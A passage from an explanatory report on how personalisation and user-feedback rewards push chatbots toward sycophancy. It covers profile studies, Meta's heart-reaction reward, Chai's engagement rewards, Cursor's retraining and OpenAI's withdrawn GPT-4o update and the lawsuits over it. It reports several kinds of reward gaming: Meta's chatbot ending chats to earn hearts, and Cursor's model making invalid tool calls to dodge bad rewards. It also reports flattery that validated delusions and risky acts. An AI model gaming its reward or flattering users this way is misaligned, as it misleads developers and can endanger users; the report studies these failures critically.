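Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* describes written preferences for a whole account, instructions for a single project, and styles. Anthropic has since begun to replace styles with a feature called skills. Claude also has a memory, which is on by default for individual users. Glennon explains in *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* that after each chat, Claude picks out details such as the user's job and preferred format and adds them to a running summary.

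A user who selects "less warm" knows what she has asked for and can undo it, but she may not know that a trait inferred from her chats is affecting the replies, and the inference may be wrong. For instance, a system might infer that a user has diabetes because she asks basic questions about it, when she is a nurse preparing a leaflet. In August 2026, Anthropic began letting users view, edit and delete Claude's memories by topic, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports. Claude now saves sensitive information, such as health, religion and political beliefs, only if the user turns this on. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude never stores some details, including criminal history and immigration status.

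Both companies have also published rules about what a model may change to suit a user. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, lets users change the style of replies and allows a model to show sympathy for a user's view. But the model should give the same facts however the user phrases the question, and should not change its position just to agree. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask Claude for a different tone, crude language or blunter feedback. Claude may choose what to emphasise and may deliver bad news with compassion, but it should not tell even white lies or be deliberately vague to avoid upsetting someone.

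### Do profiles and memories increase agreement?

Chatbots often use a profile or memory by adding it to the prompt as text, without retraining. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect on sycophancy with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

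Each model answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without background and the percentage-point change with each kind of background.

| Model | No background | Chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
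| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information about the student. Unrelated conversations also raised Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9, so some of the effect may come from prompt length alone. The Llama results are less reliable because the researchers had to discard many histories that made the model write nonsense.

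The students also rated explanations of political topics, written with and without their chat history. The history alone did not make the explanations significantly closer to the students' views. The explanations moved closer, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer those views correctly. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses about their politics were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%.

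Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, each suited to a particular user, and gave them to 14 models. A one-paragraph profile of that user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect. A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered agreement by 1.45 points, while long conversations that revealed a user's personality raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they were a different user's conversations.

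The profile's effect also shrank when a long conversation separated it from the message. After the technical conversation, for example, adding the profile increased agreement by 3.87 points. A profile placed at the start of a long chat may therefore matter less by the end.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared user profiles with memories that the software retrieves when they seem relevant. On their scale of 0 to 100, a lower score means the reply moved further towards the user's preferences. GPT-5.4 scored 76.2 with no background, 72.9 with retrieved memories and 10.3 with a profile. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of replies switched to the opposite side.

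Not all of these large drops represent errors, because replies should sometimes reflect a user's preferences. Someone who hates crowds should get different holiday suggestions from someone who loves them. But profiles also lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 points on questions whose answers don't depend on the user, such as school mathematics problems.

Asking the models to first consider whether the background was relevant stopped most unnecessary personal references, but only partly restored neutrality. When GPT-5.4-mini had a profile and memories, this check raised its score from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 when it had no background.

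Memory can also make a chatbot agree that the user told it something when they didn't. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this by including questions about things the user never mentioned.

### Warm and accurate at the same time

Using a single tone for everyone also has drawbacks. A beginner needs explanations that an expert would find tedious, and someone who uses a screen reader may have to listen to a description of every emoji. People can also reasonably decide how they want a chatbot to speak to them, which supports settings they choose more than traits a system infers.

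Some evidence suggests that tailoring helps. Volunteers in the PReF study usually preferred replies fitted to their taste. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, training on warm ShareGPT replies raised Llama's counselling score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 3.47 to 4.28. Neither result shows that people understood the replies better or made better decisions, which would be stronger evidence for tailoring.

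One way to keep these benefits is to teach a model when to be warm. Shi and colleagues built a set of 4,803 training examples in which the tone depended on the subject. Replies about mathematics, logic and law were direct, those about medicine and safety were professional, and those offering emotional support were warm. Replies to questions that invited sycophancy were firm. For comparison, they trained other models on the same questions with warm replies throughout.

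Even the always-warm models stayed within 3 points of their original accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and multiple-choice medical questions. This supports the idea that models can be both warm and accurate, although the researchers had chosen training data similar to the tests. Constant warmth reduced honesty more. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, it lowered Llama's score from 50% to 27%, and the other two models also got worse. With a tone suited to the subject, Llama scored 42%, and all three models were more honest than their always-warm versions.

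Sycophancy was harder to reduce. In a test where the model had to choose between a sycophantic answer and an alternative, the original Llama chose the alternative only 3.7% of the time. Training with varied tones raised this only to 9.6%, though that was the largest improvement for Llama in any of the supervised experiments.

Written instructions had similar limits. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply lowered its accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided this loss and gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts tested. But even with the most effective prompt against sycophancy, the model gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time.

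Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They have not tested either idea. A kind but accurate reply to the woman planning a café would recognise how much the plan means to her and still question her customer numbers.

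## Meta's use of heart reactions as a reward

In 2025, a team at Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, to write replies that users would mark with a heart. The chatbot received more hearts, but it also began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking.

In this experiment, the product's users judged the replies. Their judgements are free and extremely numerous, and users know what they wanted from a reply, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to guess. But hearts are harder to learn from than annotators' comparisons. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, and a missing heart may mean that the user disliked the reply or only that they never use reactions. Developers can also instruct annotators to put truthfulness first, while nobody tells users what a heart should mean.

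Written feedback is lopsided too, but toward criticism. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 17% criticised the previous reply, 1% praised it, and the other 82% expressed no clear opinion.

### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Companion apps were using such signals before Meta did. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work on Chai, an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The researchers used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

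Their reward models learned from whether users kept writing, whether they pressed the button for a new reply, and how many stars out of four they gave. For the first signal, the researchers assumed that the last reply or two in a conversation had bored the user and that all earlier replies had been engaging. A reply could therefore count as boring even if the user stopped for an unrelated reason, such as getting off the bus.

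The researchers did not retrain the chatbot, but used the reward models to pick the best of four drafts of each reply. According to the paper, this made conversations up to 70% longer. A 30-day test on new users compared two of the signals:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
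| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. Star ratings were less useful, since 84% of them were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings barely changed conversation length, while one that predicted three or more stars raised it by 9.8%, so the rare bad ratings seem to have been the informative ones.

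Irvine and colleagues took long conversations and return visits as evidence that users enjoyed themselves, but they measured nothing that could distinguish enjoyment from habit. The paper also still has placeholders for some figures.

### Predicting a heart

Meta's team chose hearts partly because they are linked to retention, meaning whether people keep using the chatbot. Retention takes weeks to measure and is hard to trace to a particular reply, while a heart is attached to one message and usually given soon after it.

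The team trained a reward model on a million conversations, 100,000 of which included a heart reaction. Hearts were about a hundred times as common in the training data as in ordinary use. The model estimates the probability that a reply will receive a heart, and it uses the same cross-entropy loss as a reward model trained on comparisons.

Unlike the Bradley–Terry approach, this method trains the reward model without pairs of replies to the same prompt. A heart may reflect the reply, an earlier part of the conversation or the user's habits, and training has to separate these influences. To test how much the lack of pairs matters, the team took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one randomly chosen reply from each pair and labelled it "preferred" or "rejected". A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the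 full comparisons. The test was probably easier than learning from hearts, because each label still came from an annotator who had seen both replies, whereas users give hearts without comparing replies.

Given one reply with a heart and one without, the finished model scored the first higher 85% of the time. The team also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes those versions had produced in how often users reacted with a heart in live tests.

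The model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Users tended to give hearts to factual answers they believed were right, but they also gave them for encouragement and for pleasant endings to a chat. The team concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### Combining hearts with helpfulness and safety

A chatbot trained only to earn hearts would have little reason to be accurate or safe. The team therefore added the heart score to two existing rewards:

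R = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × heart score

They trained three versions, with w set to 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a higher heart score can make up for lower helpfulness. With w = 0.3, a reply that gains one point on the heart score can lose up to 0.43 points of helpfulness (0.3 / 0.7) and still get a higher total. With w = 0.1, it can lose only 0.14.

In the live test, the team compared the heart-trained versions with the baseline on a million prompts per version. They measured helpfulness and safety separately, on fixed sets of prompts.

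| | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies that broke safety rules | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% rise means about 280 more per million prompts. The smaller rise of 9.7% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

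The team reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, yet concludes that the method maintained safety and helpfulness. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a learned reward is usually arbitrary. If the helpfulness model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means that people would prefer the heart-trained reply to the baseline's about 48% of the time, and 0.25 means about 44%. If so, the moderate version was almost as helpful as the baseline, but the aggressive one was noticeably less helpful.

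### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had already been giving the most.

The chatbot also started ending conversations for no reason. In one example, a user greeted it and the high-scoring reply was that it had been nice chatting. In another, someone typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many closing questions, such as whether the user needed more help.

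This happened because users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The end of a pleasant conversation prompts both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two occur together. Reinforcement learning then produced more farewells, including in conversations that had barely started. If hearts were a good reward because they predicted that users would return, cutting conversations short could work against that goal.

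The farewells explain little of the rise in hearts, though. The aggressive version included "bye" in about 2 more replies per hundred than the baseline did. If those replies were twice as likely as the average to receive a heart, they would raise the heart rate by about 2%, but it rose by 28%. Most of the gain presumably came from the brighter tone. It is less clear whether that counts as reward hacking, because some users may have found the cheerful replies more comforting, and others may have pressed the heart out of politeness.

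### Limiting the weight of hearts

The team responded by lowering the weight. The moderate version didn't say goodbye repeatedly, but "bye" still appeared in almost three times as many of its replies as in the baseline's. A lower weight reduces the incentive to exploit hearts but doesn't correct what the reward model has learned about them.

The team also suggested, but had not tested, using helpfulness as a constraint, so that the heart score would count only for replies above a chosen helpfulness threshold. A high heart score could then no longer make up for a reply below that threshold, as it can in a weighted sum. This should stop the chatbot from answering a greeting with a farewell, if the helpfulness model scores such replies low. It would do less about warm replies containing mistakes that the helpfulness model fails to detect.

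Another group at Meta gave hearts a much smaller role. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They took their main reward from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. They also tried to predict users' hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, written feedback and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and kept only the predictions of thumbs-up reactions and continued conversation, which they used to choose examples for the model to imitate.

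Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long live tests. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in activity among active users. In the exception, version 12, activity among active users fell by 2.9% and the replies were full of emoji. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern in their experiments, where a learned reward rises while performance on the real goal falls.

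Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The limit helps guard against exploiting the reward model's errors, but the goal is still engagement, so the limit doesn't protect users if engaging replies are bad for them.

User signals may work better where people can check the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its programming model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In live tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

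Cursor's developers also encountered reward hacking. They had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, because these never received a bad reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The developers fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures and the second by changing the reward.

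Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each hack soon shows up as a bug. This is more convincing for code than for companionship, because a programmer notices when the model hasn't changed the file, while a lonely user may be glad of a warm reply that doesn't help her.

### Learning from what users write

A heart shows that a user liked a reply, but a written message can explain what was wrong with one. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, estimated that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat ask for another attempt and contain some feedback. They had a model rewrite the criticised reply using the feedback, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In a version with simulated users who pointed out faulty steps in mathematical solutions, average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose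 from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewriting. They show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its original reply. The training signal for a token is

ln[P(token, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token, given the conversation alone)]

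Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model adds a full sentence, and the user complains. The model gives the extra words a lower probability given the complaint. If the probability of one of those words drops from 60% to 10%, the word's training signal is ln(0.1 / 0.6) = −1.79, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations.

The researchers used 14,000 WildChat conversations to improve an 8-billion-parameter model on every benchmark they tested, mostly by one to three points. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on a general chat test but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The method doesn't need ratings or a reward model, but it relies on the user's reaction to indicate what the reply should have been. If a user objects to a correct answer and the model tends to back down, training could teach it to give the wrong answer from the start.

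Researchers disagree about how much models can learn from such feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on it improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Strong models given the feedback also did not necessarily write better replies than without it.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback improves models' answers and that the AI judges used in such studies fail to detect the improvement. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise the answers with and without feedback. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, while a large model fixed 95.6% and 86.3% respectively. On real conversations, the large model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it. But when only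 the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time.

The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real conversations. For real conversations, the automatic check of whether a complaint had been resolved agreed poorly with human annotators (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had also removed about half of the real feedback because it reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe, that should not change the answer for everyone.

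### When approval is the wrong lesson

Users also complain about replies that are right. Peng and colleagues found that people often respond angrily when a chatbot properly refuses a dangerous request. They trained a reward model on about 186,000 examples of feedback from WildChat, including 572 such complaints whose labels they had corrected. The model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time with these corrections, but only 28.5% of the time without them. However, the corrections also reduced how often it scored a useful answer above an unnecessary refusal, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

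In other respects, the reward model learned well from the complaints. On a test that pairs correct answers with more attractively presented wrong ones, its larger version scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. People who write back to a chatbot often point out its mistakes, whereas Meta's heart model had mainly learned tone.

Users' ratings can reflect a harm only if the users notice it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. OpenAI used the same kind of signal in a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025. The study looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. Users approved of these conversations more often than average. Approval was also above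 average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that went against their values, and these users often said they regretted what they had done.

The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues had a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. The prompts invited the chatbot to confirm a doubtful claim or make a personal decision for the user. Choosing the highest-scoring reply barely changed how often the chatbot did so. Adding such a model to a reward based on users' approval might therefore dilute the bias in their ratings, but it would not reliably counteract it.

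## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Four days after the rollout began, OpenAI started to withdraw the update because it flattered people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two public explanations, put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. As with Meta's heart reactions, the ratings came from the product's own users, but this time the resulting model reached all of them.

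### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that the chatbot was calling them geniuses. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

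According to OpenAI's second and fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Such a change takes effect quickly because it needs no retraining, but it alters replies less than further training does. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

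OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the most extreme flattery, but it returned hundreds of millions of people to a model that OpenAI considered too flattering.

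### OpenAI's account of the cause

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several rewards based on whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

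An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can have this effect together. Suppose the combined reward for an honest reply is 0.5 higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.2. Before training, the model writes both kinds of reply equally often. Under the formula for the best possible policy, with β = 0.1, training without the changes makes its replies honest 99% of the time. One change lowers this to 95%, two lower it to 73%, and all three lower it to 27%, because the flattering reply now has the higher reward. A developer who tested each change separately would see only the drop from 99% to 95%. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and then evaluates the combined model, but at that time its evaluations did not measure sycophancy.

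OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have" played a part. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI did not disclose in either of its two statements what the main reward measured, how much weight each reward had, or how it converted ratings into a reward.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams found training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This may well explain why the April version was worse than the March one, but if the thumbs reward was new in April, it does not explain why the March version was already too flattering.

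OpenAI's two statements also differ on how new the use of ratings was. The first describes ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, while the second lists them as an additional reward in this update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about the second statement, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, although it had collected them for a couple of years. Both statements could be true if earlier training used the ratings less directly, for example to choose which replies the model should imitate.

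### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The update generally did well on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and some high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec already told models to avoid it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic developed a test for it in 2022.

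The company also ran an A/B test, in which some users receive a new version while others keep the old one. The company compared the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how much they used the product. Four employees told the New York Times that the version OpenAI released had stood out among the candidates because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day.

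Expert testers, who try each model by hand in what the company calls "vibe checks", were less happy. OpenAI acknowledges that some felt the model was slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had warned that the version felt off, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts may differ partly over what counts as flagging a problem, since OpenAI admits it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

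OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good test results. It launched the model, citing the positive response from users, and later said the launch was the wrong decision.

The trial could not have settled the matter, because it scored the model on much the same approval that the model had just been trained to earn. As in the café example, a vote for praise counts the same whether the plan deserves it or the user simply enjoys it, and adding more users would not separate the two. The result of a useful test would have to depend on the plan's merit. For instance, testers could give the chatbot the same plan with and without a fatal flaw and check whether its praise changes.

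In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But the withdrawn version had also done well on daily return, which covers more than a single reply. Counting return visits would not reveal the fault if people came back for the flattery. Measuring satisfaction over months might have revealed it, if users eventually tired of the praise or regretted decisions it had encouraged.

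Users noticed the problem soon after the full release. This is consistent with the trial, because the complaints came from the most vocal users and average ratings could have stayed high. A public release also lets people see one another's conversations. People learn little from having their own idea called brilliant, but they may become suspicious when they see the chatbot encourage someone else's plan for a soggy cereal café.

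### Later measures and the GPT-5 figures

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and announce even subtle updates, and it considered offering volunteers an early trial. The first commitment addresses the April decision most directly, but it depends on managers being willing to delay a product that users like.

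OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The company had trained the model not to agree too readily, using examples that would normally lead a model to do so. OpenAI had also scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%.

These percentages come from prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, so they do not measure how often ordinary users encountered it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the underlying scores as 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length before answering. The GPT-4o tested was the one in use that summer, and OpenAI gave no score for the withdrawn update.

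The system card also includes a preliminary measurement from real conversations. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This measurement is more relevant to ordinary use, but OpenAI published only the relative declines, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy was with either model.

Using a sycophancy score as a reward also makes similar scores less reliable as a test, because a model can learn to avoid what the scoring method detects, such as lavish compliments, while still agreeing with users in ways the method misses. OpenAI does not say whether the tests used the same scoring method as the training. The declines are large enough that a real improvement is likely, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

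OpenAI later worked on how its chatbot responds to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it consulted more than 170 mental health experts on an update released on 3 October, which reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. Those standards cover much more than sycophancy, including whether the chatbot recognises distress and directs people to support.

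### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI announced GPT-5, it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on the day of its release, and some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

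Just over a week after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier". *GPT-5 is supposed to be nicer now* (Ha, 2025) reports that the changes included small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI distinguished these from flattery, but that distinction holds only if the chatbot reserves such praise for good questions.

Demand for GPT-4o extended beyond a few devoted users. When Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI models, had people compare GPT-4o with GPT-5, they preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%, with 9% ties. Surge AI nevertheless described GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" in its write-up. The lead is small, but it suggests that a developer who relied only on such ratings would have had no reason to replace the more sycophantic model.

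OpenAI also faced commercial pressure to make ChatGPT appeal to users. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. That share may still be many people, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. It also understates the model's appeal if only paying subscribers could select it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026)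 reports that some users were so distressed that they began building their own versions.

### The lawsuits

By then, GPT-4o was also the subject of lawsuits. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, grouped twelve cases against OpenAI before one court. In their petition, the plaintiffs alleged that the company had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency, and listed "heightened sycophancy", persistent memory and human-like mannerisms among the features responsible. The order did not rule on these allegations.

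In one case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Another case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after the chatbot confirmed his delusions about her. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a separate suit by Soelberg's estate to proceed alongside it, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The ruling addressed whether two courts could hear related claims and did not decide what caused the deaths.

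More suits followed in October 2026. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication and praised her for refusing a blood test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that the allegations are unproven. An OpenAI spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said the company had since discontinued the model.

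On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight US states announced suits against OpenAI, after Florida had sued in June. Their main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI, by contrast, has described the April flattery as unintended. Showing that a model flattered users would not be enough to prove manipulation in the sense of bypassing their judgement.

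So far, these cases provide little evidence about the April update itself. Soelberg died more than three months after OpenAI withdrew it, and Wan died in February 2026, so the claims about their deaths concern GPT-4o in general. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but the count cannot show how many of them would have had a crisis anyway. The lawsuits may produce better evidence, because the plaintiffs expect to examine terabytes of electronic records, which could include details of how OpenAI trained the model.

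### A release error or a lasting pressure?

OpenAI treats the episode mainly as a failure of its review process, and much of the evidence supports this. Its testers sensed the problem, a competitor already had a suitable test, and OpenAI reports large declines in sycophancy since it began to measure and train against it. Anthropic's results also indicate that developers can greatly reduce sycophancy when they try. In 2026 it examined a million Claude conversations, found that Claude was most often sycophantic when people wanted relationship advice, and used the findings in training. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often on that subject as Opus 4.6, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*.

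Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy. OpenAI explained that its main reward had been holding sycophancy in check, which implies that something else was continually encouraging it. The flattering March version, the ratings that favoured GPT-4o and the alarm over GPT-5's popularity all suggest that users' approval continued to encourage sycophancy after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

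User approval may not be the only source of pressure towards sycophancy. Myra Cheng, a Stanford researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, points out that a model lacks information about which parts of a user's message are wrong and has to accept the user's framing. A chatbot given only one side of a quarrel would have this problem even if nobody had ever rated its replies. OpenAI could measure how much the ratings added to sycophancy in April by training the same model with and without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but neither of its statements reports such a comparison.

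## Experiments on chatbots that agree with their users

People who compare two replies may favour the one that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake and think the reply is correct. Either way, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement more highly.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards agreement in existing human comparisons by testing which features of a reply predicted people's choices. People were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's views, even after the researchers allowed for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models chose convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones in a "non-negligible fraction" of cases. Optimising replies against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful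 and more sycophantic. All five AI assistants in the study were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. This is consistent with the idea that training on human preferences causes sycophancy but doesn't prove it, because those assistants had also been through other training.

### When training amplifies the bias

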